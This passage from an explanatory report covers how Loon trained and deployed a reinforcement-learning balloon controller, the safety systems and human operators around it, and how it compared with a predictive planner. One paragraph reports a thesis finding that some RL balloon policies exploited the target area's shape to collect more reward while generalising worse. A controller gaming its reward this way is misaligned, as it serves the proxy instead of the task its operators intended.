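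Loon was adding types of balloon, places and services. Each combination might need its own tuned controller, which Loon expected to become unmanageable. With RL, the company could instead change the simulator or the reward and train again. Candido (2020), in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes how Loon, where he was chief technology officer, began a project called Sleepwalk with Google's AI team in Montréal. The project initially aimed only to learn a replacement as good as the existing controller.

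### Making winds to train in

Loon had years of flight records, but they contained winds only along the routes its balloons had taken. A balloon flown by a new policy would choose other altitudes and drift to places where Loon had no wind data. tkukurin (2020), in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric looney tunes using RL*, a set of reading notes on the *Nature* paper, says the records covered about ten years and gives these gaps as the reason for constructing artificial winds. Open-loop tests are limited by the same kind of gap.

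The team started from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A reanalysis combines past observations with a weather model to estimate past weather at every point of a grid, so ERA5 supplied winds for places where no balloon had been. Loon's copy covered 1979 to 2018 in hourly steps.

However, ERA5 is too smooth. Few instruments measure the stratosphere, and real winds there vary much more over short distances than the reanalysis suggests. Loon turned this weakness to use by treating the ERA5 wind as the forecast and adding random noise to create the "actual" wind:

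actual wind = ERA5 wind + noise

Without the noise, every forecast in the simulator would have been perfect. A policy trained there would have had no need to explore and would probably have performed badly on its first real flight. Fresh noise also turns one historical day into many training days, a technique called data augmentation. Saunders, Prenevost and colleagues (2023) adopted the approach for cheaper latex balloons in *Resource-Constrained Station-Keeping for Helium Balloons using Reinforcement Learning*. They used simplex noise, which varies smoothly from place to place, so nearby points have similar errors, as they do in a real forecast.

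The controller also needed a way to correct a forecast with the balloon's own measurements. Loon used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a quantity between measured points and calculates how uncertain each estimate is. With a single measurement, the correction amounts to:

estimated wind = forecast + w × (measured wind − forecast at the measured point)

The weight w is close to 1 near a recent measurement and falls towards 0 with distance in altitude, position and time. Suppose the forecast is an eastward wind of 8 metres per second at the balloon's altitude and 10 in a higher layer, but the balloon measures only 5. The forecast was 3 too high at the balloon's altitude, so if w is 0.5 for the higher layer, the estimate there falls by 1.5, from 10 to 8.5. Much higher up, w is close to 0, so the estimate stays close to the forecast, but with a large uncertainty.

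The *Loon Library* reports that this method cut the error in the immediate forecast by more than 75%. Measurements from neighbouring balloons also contributed. Loon's *1 Million Hours of Stratospheric Flight* says the company learned how to combine the two sources from data gathered over 40 million kilometres of flight.

### Inputs, actions and reward

For each layer of air, the policy received an estimate of the wind and a measure of how uncertain that estimate was. The layers were numbered relative to the balloon's altitude, so the wind just above the balloon always had the same position in the input. Other inputs described the balloon itself, including its power supply. In the version Google later released, the input is a list of 1,099 numbers. The uncertainty values allowed the policy to learn during training when exploration is worthwhile, whereas an engineer had to decide this for StationSeeker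 by choosing k.

The policy had three actions: go up, go down or stay, which ordinary software turned into pumping or venting.

The main part of the reward depends on d, the distance to the station in kilometres. Saunders and colleagues reproduce its form, and *How to Drive a Balloon*, an article on the controller, gives the distance over which it halves:

r = 1 if d is less than 50

r = 0.4 × 2^(−(d − 50)/100) otherwise

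The reward per step is 0.4 just outside the boundary, 0.2 at 150 km and 0.1 at 250 km. The sudden drop at 50 km penalizes leaving the area, while the gradual decline beyond it rewards moving closer. If the reward were 0 everywhere outside, a policy early in training would receive no reward for bringing a balloon from 250 km to 100 km.

Every position inside the circle earns the same reward, so the policy gains nothing by flying to the centre as long as it can stay within the boundary.

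According to tkukurin's notes, the reward also had a component for power efficiency. If two altitudes would both keep the balloon in range, even a small penalty for using power favours the one that needs less pumping. But when the balloon is out of range, the reward for returning quickly can outweigh that penalty.

### Learning more than an average

Loon trained the policy with a form of Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s. Ordinary Q-learning improves its estimate after each simulated step by comparing it with a target:

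target = r + γ × (highest Q in the next state)

Suppose the balloon earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.9 and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 5. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the current estimate is 5, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights to move the estimate towards 5.5. Over many steps, a later success or failure changes the estimated values of the decisions that led to it.

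Loon's version also learns how widely the return might vary. It uses the method from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017), which models the whole distribution of returns instead of only its mean. If moving into an unfamiliar layer has equal odds of returning 10 or 2, depending on whether the wind there helps, and staying in a steady wind always returns 6, ordinary Q-learning would learn a value of 6 for both actions. The quantile method would also learn that moving could return either 10 or 2.

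It does this by estimating quantiles, the values below which given shares of the outcomes fall. Loon's network estimated 51 of them for each action. For the 90% quantile, training penalizes an estimate that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the penalties balance when 90% of the outcomes lie below the estimate. Other ratios produce the other quantiles.

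The standard algorithm averages the quantiles and picks the action with the highest mean, so estimating them doesn't by itself make the controller cautious about bad outcomes. It would score the gamble and the certain 6 equally. Researchers use the method mainly because estimating the full distribution often produces a better policy. Any caution has to come from the reward or from a safety layer, and Loon put a safety layer around the network.

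The network was small by current standards. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes seven hidden layers of 600 units each, trained across many computers for more than a month in Loon's production simulator. Running the finished network takes very little computing, which Candido regards as a major advantage over a method that must search through possible plans during the flight.

### Peru, July 2019

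The policy did much better than the existing controller in simulation, but that did not show it would work in real winds. In July 2019, Loon flew one balloon above Peru with an early learned controller, cannelloni7, and another nearby with StationSeeker. Both were supposed to stay close to a device on the ground that measured the mobile signal.

Candido reports that cannelloni7 kept its balloon closer to the device throughout the test, and that neither balloon needed human intervention. The learned controller also followed a smoother path, though the team might have expected a rougher one. A chart in the *Loon Library* shows that cannelloni7 spent more time within 50 km of the target and avoided the long drifts away from it that StationSeeker made.

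Loon ran the test to find out whether differences between its simulator and the real stratosphere would stop the policy from working at all, and they did not. The test used only one balloon for each controller, so it is weak evidence about which was better in general. Two balloons that start near each other can end up in different winds, and one unlucky drift takes hours to reverse.

### 39 days over the Pacific

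Loon then ran a larger trial with a later version, perciatelli44. Over 39 days, the learned controller steered balloons near a point on the equator in the Pacific for a total of nearly 3,000 flight hours, an average of about three balloons at a time. Loon chose a location where the controller's predecessor, StationSeeker, was known to do very well, which made the comparison a hard test.

Figures from the *Nature* paper, as tkukurin's notes give them, were:

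| | perciatelli44 | StationSeeker |
|---|---|---|
| Time within 50 km | 79% | 72% |
| Power for altitude control, within 50 km | 29 W | 33 W |
| Power for altitude control, 50–100 km away | 55 W | 39 W |
| Time to return within 50 km | 3.3 hours | 5.0 hours |

*How to Drive a Balloon* reports matching differences of 7 percentage points in time on target and 4 watts in power. The 7-point gain adds about 1.7 hours of coverage a day. It also cuts time out of range by a quarter, which is probably the better measure for an internet service.

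The two controllers used power differently. StationSeeker tended to head straight for the target, fly past it and turn back. Perciatelli44 approached the target less often and moved less while in range. In an example from Greaves and Castro's simulator, StationSeeker flies to the centre of the circle and the wind pushes it out, while perciatelli44 stays in longer by keeping near the edge. This fits the reward, which is the same at the edge as at the centre. Once outside, perciatelli44 pumped harder and got back sooner. Based on the averages in the table, a return would have taken it about 180 watt-hours, compared with 195 for StationSeeker.

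Accounts of the trial disagree about whether RL saved power overall. Candido and Axios' *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* (2020) say it did. Cosmos' *AI makes its mark in the stratosphere* describes power use as comparable, and Osprey's *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, a commentary that accompanied the *Nature* paper, calls it similar. Both descriptions could be reasonable given the table. If the lower figures apply only within 50 km, and the higher ones to all the time outside, the averages come to 34.5 W for perciatelli44 and 34.7 W for StationSeeker. On that reading, the learned controller provided more coverage for nearly the same power. The 4-watt saving would apply only while the balloon was in range, which is also when the communications equipment has most use for the power.

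This is good evidence that the learned controller was better at this place and time, because the trial was a controlled comparison with an established controller and lasted more than five weeks. But the 3,000 hours provide less information than 3,000 independent tests would, since a balloon that is out of range at noon is likely to be out of range at one o'clock.

The location limits the result more seriously. Osprey, an atmospheric physicist at Oxford, points out that station-keeping needs winds that blow in different directions at heights the balloon can reach. Such conditions last for months at a time above the equator but are less reliable elsewhere, and usually lie outside the height range of a single balloon. During the trial, disturbances from higher latitudes also reached the tropical stratosphere and probably made the task easier. These winds should have helped both controllers,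 so they do not explain the difference between them. But because the winds were so favorable, the 79% figure does not show how well the system would work in other places, such as northern Europe.

The controller scored higher over the Pacific than in its simulated evaluation. According to tkukurin's notes, this was because the evaluation deliberately included a high proportion of difficult conditions. The notes add that Bellemare and colleagues do not report how the controller performed in difficult real conditions. The abstract also reports deployments at several other locations around the world and describes the controller as robust to natural variation in the winds, but only the Pacific trial has a detailed comparison.

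### From the trial to Kenya

After the Pacific flights, Loon began using the learned controller in its normal operations. Candido writes that the transition was unusually quick and smooth and improved performance "on almost every axis", and that as far as Loon knew, this was the first use of RL in a production aerospace system. Loon began its first commercial service in Kenya in July 2020, and *How to Drive a Balloon* reports that the new controller was steering the fleet there. RL in a paid service would be at the top level of the maturity scale that Tang and colleagues use. Loon did not include a comparison like the one from the Pacific, so it is unclear how much the controller improved performance in Kenya.

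The 79% result is for the controller in the *Nature* paper, which did only station-keeping. The *Loon Library* says this simplification was for academic purposes. The production controllers that served Loon's customers also had to avoid restricted flight areas and bad weather. Storms well below a balloon can damage it through turbulence and electrical activity, and tall clouds can cool its lifting gas until it loses buoyancy.

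RL ran only the steering controller, the lowest of three layers in Loon's navigation software. The top layer, the Dispatcher, assigned each balloon a region to serve and an arrival time. The middle layer, Cartographer, used global forecasts to work out the best direction of travel from every point on the map. The steering controller then chose altitudes that would carry the balloon in that direction or keep it near its target. A balloon launched from Puerto Rico towards Kenya might first have to head away from Kenya to catch a faster wind, and that detour came from Cartographer's map rather than the learned policy. Loon had flown prototypes of learned controllers that could follow these maps, control propellers or coordinate several balloons. It expected all its future steering controllers to use RL, though an older controller based on tree search, which compares possible sequences of moves,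 also remained in production.

Those plans ended when Loon closed in 2021 for commercial reasons. Kowatek's *How stratospheric balloons navigate the skies* cites the high cost of years of development. Loon closed within two years of the learned controller's first flight over Peru, which left little time for rare failures to appear in commercial service.

Google released perciatelli44 and StationSeeker with its simulator in 2022, so outside researchers could test the controllers against other methods. Bellemare, Castro and colleagues had argued in their abstract that the task was too complex for conventional control techniques. That argument has not held up well in simulation. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictive controller that kept simulated balloons within the target radius for 24% more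 time than perciatelli44 did.

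## What kept the balloons safe, and what did people still do?

Loon's learned controller could only tell a balloon to rise, sink or stay at its height. Ordinary software and people handled everything else, from limiting the pressure in the envelope to ending the flight. The balloons' safety therefore depended mostly on the system around the controller.

According to the *Loon Library*, the steering controllers, including the learned policy, ran in data centres and sent altitude commands to the balloons by satellite, with a typical round trip of one to three minutes. That was fast enough for steering, since a balloon takes hours to cross its height range, but too slow for responding to a sudden loss of altitude. Computers on the balloon therefore handled anything urgent, while the data centres made the decisions that needed wind forecasts or information about the whole fleet.

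### When a balloon lost contact

Each balloon could communicate over two independent satellite networks and, when in range, Loon's own radio network. If it lost contact with the ground software, its avionics (the flight-control electronics) took it to the last altitude the ground had ordered and held it there. The avionics also prevented the pump from over-pressurizing the balloon and kept the battery above a minimum level that the ground software had set.

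If no link worked for a set time, typically three hours, the avionics ended the flight. Small explosive charges released blades that cut holes in the top of the balloon to let the helium out, and a parachute slowed the descent. Loon chose three hours to give a network fault time to clear without letting the balloon drift too far. The avionics also stored a map of populated and sensitive areas and would not fire the charges above them.

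This was a fallback controller with an unusually drastic last step, because a balloon cannot stop and wait for help. It mainly protected against failures on the balloon. The timer ran only while the balloon could not get a message to a satellite, so an outage in Loon's data centres would not have triggered it. Loon acknowledged that a long outage there could have forced it to ground the entire fleet.

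The battery reserve mattered because nobody could track or command a balloon without power. Loon gave the highest battery priority to the core avionics, the satellite links and the termination system, followed by heaters for the other electronics and steering away from forbidden airspace. The internet service came last, along with station-keeping, the steering that kept a balloon in place to provide it. Station-keeping was the learned policy's main task, so that task was among the first to lose power.

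The termination system could fire by accident. In one early design, which exposed more of the electronics on top of the balloon, electrical surges from storms set off the charges in flight. Engineers reproduced the fault on the ground with a large Tesla coil, then put a metal cage over the top of the balloon to carry the current around the electronics. Loon still preferred an unnecessary descent to a balloon that nobody could control, so an armed charge would also fire if its circuit board lost power for about a minute.

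### Forbidden airspace

A typical balloon flew over 15 countries and crossed borders more than 200 times. Some countries had not given Loon permission to enter, and military operations closed other areas. Because the winds were hard to forecast, Loon could make it less likely that a balloon would enter these areas but could not guarantee that it would stay out.

The first protection was in Cartographer's long-distance maps, which showed the estimated days to the target from every point on the globe. The software worked backwards from the target, adding the time for each six-hour drift to the value of the point where the drift ended. Loon gave every point inside a forbidden area a starting value of 100 days. High values then spread to surrounding places from which the wind might carry a balloon in.

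Suppose the map weights each outcome by its probability. At one altitude, a balloon has a 90% chance of drifting to a point 12 days from the target and a 10% chance of entering a forbidden area. The value of that choice is

0.25 + 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 100 = 21.05 days

Another altitude leads reliably to a point 18 days away, for a total of 18.25 days, so the balloon takes the slower route. If the chance of entry were 5%, the first altitude would come to 16.65 days and the balloon would take the risk. The 100 days discourage entry without ruling it out, like a penalty in a reward.

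Loon therefore also used a system called Oracle to estimate directly how likely each balloon was to enter a forbidden area. Oracle simulated the coming flight many times, adding different random errors to the wind forecast. If the risk was too high, the dispatching software took the balloon off its normal task and assigned it to a controller called AwayNoFly, which followed a map that led away from all forbidden areas. AwayNoFly kept control until the balloon reached a place where the chance of entry over the next 12 hours was below 10%.

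Entering a no-fly zone usually meant a breach of permission or extra work for air traffic control. A 10% risk would be far too high if it meant a collision. Loon also kept updating the risk estimate after handing the balloon back. AwayNoFly was probably not a learned controller, since Loon describes its learned map-following controllers as prototypes.

Loon calls its record of avoiding forbidden areas excellent, but its description of the system does not include figures on how often balloons entered one. The maps, Oracle and the steering controllers all relied on the same wind forecasts, so a forecast error larger than Oracle's random variations could have caused errors in all of them. If the pump failed, a balloon could drift into a forbidden country regardless of the software's commands, which was partly why Loon was developing a two-pump design.

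### Storms

In December 2016, several balloons had problems while crossing the Andes, where the jet stream was creating large waves of rising and sinking air. Loon's data suggested that the turbulence had swung the equipment hanging below a balloon far enough to hit the envelope. On other flights, electrical discharges from storms probably made or enlarged holes in the balloons, and Loon had to land them within days.

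The software treated each storm as a temporary forbidden area that a balloon could cross if it was high enough. Every 15 minutes, it received new data on cloud heights and on an index of storm activity. The minimum safe altitude was 5,000 feet above the highest cloud within 100 km. If the storm index reached 2.5 anywhere within that distance, the minimum was at least 60,000 feet.

| Highest cloud within 100 km | Highest storm index | Minimum safe altitude |
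|---|---|---|
| 48,000 ft | 1.0 | 53,000 ft |
| 48,000 ft | 3.0 | 60,000 ft |
| 57,000 ft | 3.0 | 62,000 ft |

The balloons flew between about 50,000 and 70,000 feet, so they usually had room to climb. If a storm formed directly below, the balloon climbed, and a flight engineer could release powder ballast to make it rise faster. A controller could also choose a wind that would carry the balloon away from the storm.

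Loon represented storms the same way as forbidden airspace, so it could reuse its existing avoidance software for both hand-written and learned controllers. The rule also excluded altitudes that a policy might have needed to stay near its target, so the commercial fleet may have performed worse than the Pacific results suggest.

### Changing software during a flight

Flights could last more than 300 days, so Loon often had to update software while balloons were in the air. It updated systems less often if mistakes in them would be harder to reverse. Loon released new data-centre software at least once a week and updated the communications equipment every four to six weeks. It never updated the avionics after launch, although it reviewed known bugs and could have fixed a dangerous one in flight.

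Loon could easily replace the learned policy from the ground without changing the software that kept a balloon under control.

Loon tested updates to airborne equipment on one balloon first, usually for about a day, and then sent them to progressively larger groups. Sometimes the test balloon drifted out of range and the team had to start again with another. Some faults still got through, and Loon permanently disabled the communications equipment on two of the hundreds of balloons it flew, but their separate avionics kept working and both landed normally. Loon considered this acceptable because it believed frequent small updates were safer than occasional large ones.

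Loon was less careful with configuration changes, which alter a program's settings rather than its code. Engineers could make them quickly, which was useful in an emergency, but they did not always test them on a few balloons first. Loon later called this practice a "ticking time bomb", although it never caused a disaster. A single control system served the whole fleet, so one wrong setting could have affected every balloon. Engineers could also adjust some of the onboard limits from the ground, including the contact-loss timer and the battery reserve, so a bad change could have weakened the fallback controller at the same time as the system it backed up.

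### The flight engineers

In *1 Million Hours of Stratospheric Flight*, Loon says its flight engineers monitored every balloon around the clock while software directed the balloons' movements. The *Library* shows that software also did most of the monitoring. Each balloon produced thousands of readings a minute, and Loon thought people could not reliably spot a rare problem in that much data.

The software raised an alert, which Loon called an exception, when something left its normal range, such as when a balloon was low on helium or power or was heading for restricted airspace. Any engineer on duty could take the alert and was then responsible for resolving it. Engineers were not assigned to particular balloons the way pilots are assigned to aircraft. This let a small team supervise a fleet that reached more than 90 balloons in the air at once, and Loon could call in off-duty engineers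 when the workload rose.

Engineers relied on the alert rules to know where to look, so a kind of failure that nobody had anticipated might not trigger an alert. Loon recognized this dependence and described constantly improving the rules as fundamental to safety.

Engineers could override the automation by changing the settings of the Dispatcher (which gave balloons their tasks), assigning a balloon a different steering controller, or sending it an altitude command directly. Loon encouraged them to use the Dispatcher where possible and let software work out the details. If an automated system failed, their priority was to repair it or limit the damage, rather than do its work by hand.

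People had a much larger role in landings. Engineers chose when and where a balloon would come down, coordinated with air traffic control and sent the command to cut it open. Software predicted the landing point, and Loon aimed for no more than 1% of landings to miss by over 10 km. Local teams checked conditions on the ground and collected the equipment.

Loon tracked when, why and how engineers overrode the automation, and used these records to improve it. However, its chapter on flight operations does not give the number of overrides, so readers cannot tell how often the learned policy needed human intervention in normal service.

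### Overriding the first tack

In Loon's early years, people often steered the balloons remotely, and they usually chose routes that were as straight as possible. Later, the navigation software began to send a balloon on a zigzag course that at times almost reversed its direction. According to Loon, the engineers were so surprised that they overrode the software.

Candido, who had created the system, had to study the plan for some time before he understood that the software was tacking between winds. The first balloon allowed to finish the manoeuvre set a record time from Puerto Rico to Peru. This older navigation system was not trained with RL, but a learned policy can surprise people in the same way.

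Candido also describes a case in which he investigated first. In late 2017, while Loon was providing emergency internet service after Hurricane Maria, he noticed four balloons waiting over an empty patch of ocean south of Puerto Rico. He suspected a configuration error, but the forecasts showed that the wind was about to change, which would let the balloons drift straight back instead of making a long loop through South America. The wind did change, and the balloons returned sooner than they would have by the usual route.

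Both examples show that an override can be a mistake. The engineers compared the software's choice with what they would have done, although the software was using far more wind data. Mistaken overrides are also hard to detect, because nobody sees what the original plan would have achieved. Loon only discovered that tacking was faster because it later let a balloon finish the maneuver.

The engineers still had reason to override the system. They couldn't explain what it was doing, and overriding it would probably only slow the journey, while ignoring a real fault might have lost a balloon. The system's creator chose these stories to illustrate clever behaviour, so they give little evidence of how often an override prevented a bad outcome. They do suggest that engineers should investigate an unusual route, and that an immediate override makes more sense when a balloon is approaching a safety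 limit. With balloons, engineers often have hours to examine a forecast before a decision becomes hard to reverse.

### How much credit does the learned policy deserve?

*The Loon Collection*, the company's public archive, covers nearly 2,100 flights between August 2011 and May 2021. The *Library* puts the total at more than 1.9 million flight hours, or an average of about 38 days per flight. Loon calls its safety record exceptional, but its chapter on aviation safety gives no count of accidents, injuries or near misses.

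The number of hours is also small compared with aviation's safety targets. Loon cites a target for passenger aircraft of 1.5 fatal accidents per 100 million flight hours. At that rate, 1.9 million hours would produce about 0.03 fatal accidents, so even a perfect record could not show that the balloons met the target. Loon considered the measure a poor fit anyway, because its balloons carried nobody and the danger to others depended on how many people and aircraft were below.

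Most of this record cannot be credited to RL. Loon had passed one million flight hours, about half of the total, by July 2019, the month of the learned controller's first test over Peru. The learned controller probably steered for only a minority of the remaining hours, because its established use was station-keeping, and Loon says each balloon spent only a small fraction of its life over a service area with its equipment switched on.

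The surrounding system would also have limited the damage from many of the policy's mistakes. If a faulty policy had ordered every balloon to descend continuously, the avionics would have stopped the pump before the pressure became dangerous, and the power software would have protected the battery reserve. AwayNoFly could have taken over any balloon that drifted towards forbidden airspace, and engineers could have switched the fleet to an older controller. Loon would have lost internet coverage but probably few balloons.

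The policy may still have contributed to safety. Loon's production versions took part in avoiding storms and restricted areas, and a balloon that stays near its target makes fewer long trips through other countries' airspace. To measure that contribution, Loon would have had to compare how often balloons under each controller triggered AwayNoFly, suffered storm damage or needed an engineer. It could have made this comparison because it kept an older controller in production alongside the learned ones.

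## Would a planner have steered the balloons better?

The older controller that Loon kept in production was a planner. It used a model of the balloon and the winds to predict where different sequences of commands would lead, then followed the best one. Bellemare, Castro and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that poor wind data and the need for real-time decisions ruled out conventional control, which includes planning. Saunders and colleagues argue in more detail that a planner cannot calculate what exploring an unfamiliar wind is worth, because a change of altitude affects the distance to the station in a complicated way and no simple formula describes the forecast errors. The planner also has to save power while exploring.

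### Loon's case against tree search

Loon's planners used tree search, in which the number of possible sequences multiplies at every decision. With three choices an hour, there are 59,049 possible ten-hour plans and about 282 billion possible 24-hour plans. Software can prune unpromising branches, but Candido says that even aggressive pruning led to suboptimal plans. For this reason, one of Loon's tree-search controllers, the Very Simple Planner, looked only eight to ten hours ahead. It still had an advantage over earlier controllers because it accounted for the balloon's available power and how fast the balloon could climb or sink.

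Loon also found that tree search relied too heavily on the forecast. It chose routes that a small change in the wind would spoil, which caused problems where a balloon had to navigate precisely. Loon could often reduce this problem, but only by using much more computation than simpler methods needed to find similar routes.

The third complaint was about engineering work. Loon used simplified models of its balloons to reduce the computation the search needed, and engineers had to tune and maintain a model for each type. But Loon also needed a good simulator of each new balloon to train an RL policy for it, which weakens this argument for RL.

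### A public simulator

Google released the Balloon Learning Environment in February 2022. Greaves and Castro explain that it generates its wind forecasts with a variational autoencoder, to avoid distributing a huge archive of past winds. A variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress examples into short codes and can then turn new codes into realistic examples. The environment adds noise to each forecast to produce the "actual" wind, as Loon's own simulator did.

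Each trial lasts two simulated days. According to the Balloon Learning Environment's documentation, a balloon can fail by running out of power, flying too low, or having too much or too little pressure in its envelope. A safety layer partly protects against each of these. If the battery charge falls below 2.5%, the layer stops the balloon from pumping in air until the charge is above 5%. During that time, the controller can still release air to rise, but it cannot pump in air to sink.

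### How a predictive controller plans

Model predictive control repeats a short cycle:

1. Estimate the machine's present state and its surroundings.
2. Use a model to find the commands with the lowest predicted cost over a fixed period, called the horizon.
3. Carry out only the first few commands.
4. Measure what happened and plan again.

Suppose a balloon is 20 km west of its station. The wind at its height blows east at 10 km/h, and a lower wind blows west at 2 km/h. The planner looks four hours ahead and adds up the balloon's squared distances from the station at the end of each hour.

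| Plan | Position after each hour (km east of station) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at this height | −10, 0, 10, 20 | 600 |
| Descend at once | −22, −24, −26, −28 | 2,520 |
| Descend after two hours | −10, 0, −2, −4 | 120 |

The planner chooses to descend after two hours. But after the first hour, the balloon has moved only 5 km, because the wind at its height was half as strong as predicted. Under the old plan, the balloon would descend an hour later, 10 km short of the station. Instead, the planner replans using the measured wind and keeps the balloon at its height for three more hours. Replanning limits the damage from a wrong forecast without requiring the planner to predict the error.

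Pasetsky and colleagues built a controller of this kind with a 12-hour horizon, divided into 240 three-minute steps. It replans every 72 minutes. To avoid a full tree search, it starts with 100 rough plans, each of which sends the balloon to a random altitude and roughly keeps it there. It also considers its previous plan and one that barely changes altitude. It picks the plan with the lowest total penalty and improves it by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each command would affect the penalty, then shifts all the commands in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this up to 100 times. Doubling the horizon roughly doubles the work, whereas in a full tree search it squares the number of sequences.

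The planner's cost function is the squared distance from the station, in kilometres, plus a battery penalty. The penalty is tiny at 15% charge, 1,250 at 10% and nearly 2,500 at 5%. At 10% charge, it adds as much as being 35 km from the station, so the cost function favours plans that save power well before the safeguard stops the pump.

### 10,000 simulated trials

Pasetsky and colleagues tested their planner and perciatelli44, Loon's learned controller, in the same 10,000 trials, which used random dates from 2011 to 2014 and random locations within 10 degrees of the equator. Both controllers received the same estimate of the winds above and below the balloon, corrected with the balloon's own measurements. The planner crudely assumed that the wind at each altitude was the same everywhere and would not change before it next replanned.

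| Average per trial | Planner | perciatelli44 |
|---|---|---|
| Time within radius | 39.4% | 31.8% |
| Power-safety violations | 8.7 | 22.1 |
| Score on perciatelli44's reward | 513 | 426 |
| Computing time per step | 0.131 s | 0.0011 s |

The paper's headline gain of 24% is relative, since 39.4 is 24% more than 31.8. In absolute terms, the planner gained 7.7 percentage points, or about 1.8 hours a day, and reduced the time out of range by about a ninth. With so many trials, chance does not plausibly explain the difference. The power-safety violations were times when the battery safeguard activated, not crashes.

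The planner needed about 120 times as much computing, but this matters little because balloons move slowly. At 0.131 seconds per balloon, one similar computer could handle a fleet of 90 in about 12 seconds out of every three minutes. Loon already ran its steering software in data centres. The need for real-time decisions therefore does not rule out this kind of planner, although it may have been a greater obstacle for the tree searches Loon had used.

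The default planner had an unrealistic advantage because it used the simulator's own balloon physics, while a planner for a real balloon would have to work with an imperfect model. But the planner still beat perciatelli44 when Pasetsky and colleagues removed most of the physics from its model, including changes in temperature and battery charge. It also won when it planned only three hours ahead. Planning 24 hours ahead instead of 12 made it worse, so looking further ahead does not always help when the wind estimate is poor.

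Other planners may do worse. Pasetsky and colleagues also tried model predictive path integral control, which samples many random plans and combines them, giving more weight to the better-scoring ones. In 1,000 trials it kept the balloon in range 30.1% of the time, about the same as perciatelli44's 29.6%. It also ended 92 of those trials early by over-pressurizing the balloon, which neither of the other two controllers did.

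More importantly, the comparison may not show perciatelli44 at its best. Loon had trained the controller in a different simulator. Google also reported results for a version fine-tuned in the public simulator, but Pasetsky and colleagues found no official release to test. From the published charts and scores, they estimate that this version would stay in range 34% to 38% of the time. The planner would still lead by more than five percentage points at 34%, but by less than two at 38%. Moving the policy between simulators could account for much of the difference. The record is not entirely clear, however, because *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* describes the released perciatelli44 as already fine-tuned for 14 million steps in the public simulator.

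The reward was probably not the problem, since the planner also scored higher on perciatelli44's own reward. Pasetsky and colleagues suggest that the network either couldn't represent a better strategy or wasn't trained enough to find one. They propose training the same network to imitate the planner. If it matched the planner's performance, the network would be good enough and the problem would lie in the original training. The result would also be a useful hybrid, with the benefit of the planner's lookahead and the network's low computing needs.

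### When the forecast is badly wrong

The learned policy, perciatelli44, did better than the planner in very unpredictable winds. Pasetsky and colleagues multiplied the simulator's forecast errors by different amounts and ran 100 trials at each level. The planner's lead shrank as the errors grew, and perciatelli44 overtook the planner when they reached about three times the usual level.

Loon found the same weakness in tree search. The planner treats its wind estimate as certain, so it will choose a route that depends on a doubtful wind if it predicts a slightly better result. Perciatelli44's inputs include the uncertainty of each wind estimate. The inputs also compress very high wind speeds, which may keep the values for extreme winds closer to those in training. A planner could also account for uncertainty, for example by adding a penalty for relying on winds that the balloon has not measured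 recently.

It is hard to know how often real forecasts would be bad enough to favour the learned policy. *RLHAB*, the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory's documentation for another balloon simulator, says station-keeping would be a straightforward planning problem with perfect forecasts, but that real forecasts occasionally get the wind direction wrong by up to 180 degrees. Occasional large errors are different from tripling every error, and a planner that replans every 72 minutes can recover from some of them. Flying both controllers in the same real winds would be the best test, but this comparison took place entirely in simulation.

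### Three scores for Loon's controller

The planner's 39.4% is not directly comparable to the 79% that perciatelli44 achieved over the Pacific, because the two figures come from very different tests. Perciatelli44 scored only 31.8% in the public simulator. AI Business quotes other results from the *Nature* paper, 55.1% for the learned controller and 40.5% for StationSeeker. These are evidently simulated results, since they do not match the Pacific figures.

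The difficulty of the winds probably explains most of this variation. The Pacific winds were favourable, while Loon's simulated evaluation was deliberately hard. The public benchmark picks times and places at random, including some with few useful winds. Loon's real balloons also flew for weeks, while each benchmark trial lasts two days.

For the same reason, we cannot use the 24% gain to predict how well the planner would have done over the Pacific. Applying it to perciatelli44's 79% would give 98%, which would require almost perfect station-keeping for 39 days. The benchmark only shows which controller does better in its own winds.

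### Balloon controllers since Loon

Researchers have continued to use RL, and some have found training slow. *Machine Learning Methods for Planning and Control of Stratospheric Balloons*, a University of Bath doctoral thesis from December 2025, notes that training often takes weeks of simulation time, which makes it difficult to retrain a controller when forecasts change. The thesis reduces training time by estimating how difficult each simulated wind field is and using those estimates to filter the training set. It also found that some policies exploited the shape of the target area by flying around it rather than through it, which earned more reward but worked less well in unfamiliar winds. A reward that favours the centre was intended to prevent this. A predictive controller needs no such training, although someone still has to choose its cost function and build its model.

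For teams of balloons, a conventional method has again proved hard to beat. Haroon and Schuler (2025), in *Distributed Area Coverage with High Altitude Balloons Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained several simulated balloons to spread out over a circle 150 km in radius. During training, a shared network combined the balloons' individual action values into a value for the whole team. Each balloon then chose its own altitude. The learned controllers performed about as well as a geometric method that divides the circle into regions and sends one balloon towards the middle of each. Haroon and Schuler expect RL to be more useful on complex missions that geometric methods cannot handle, but they did not test this.

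RL has also flown a balloon outside the Loon project. *Reinforcement Learning for Outdoor Balloon Navigation* describes a learned policy that steers an autonomous balloon between points in three dimensions, a different task from holding a position for weeks.

It is unclear how much RL contributed to the longest recent flights. The American balloon manufacturer Aerostar (2025) announced a 336-day flight by a steerable balloon, 24 days longer than Loon's record. The U.S. Naval Research Laboratory's *About RL HAB* says that Aerostar, like Loon, has used deep RL to suggest altitudes. But Aerostar (2024) credited an earlier 200-day flight to human operators using its navigation software and wind models based on machine learning. Better wind models would help any controller. In tests by Pasetsky and colleagues, correcting the forecast with the balloon's own measurements improved the planner more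 than giving it a forecast for the whole surrounding area.

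## How is reinforcement learning used in cars on public roads?

A car in traffic may have a second to recover from a bad decision, whereas a balloon has hours. Loon's balloon controller also made its training mistakes in a simulator, but a well-known early experiment let a real car learn by trial and error. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a car to follow its lane on a road with a safety driver at the wheel. The reward was the distance the car covered before the driver took over.

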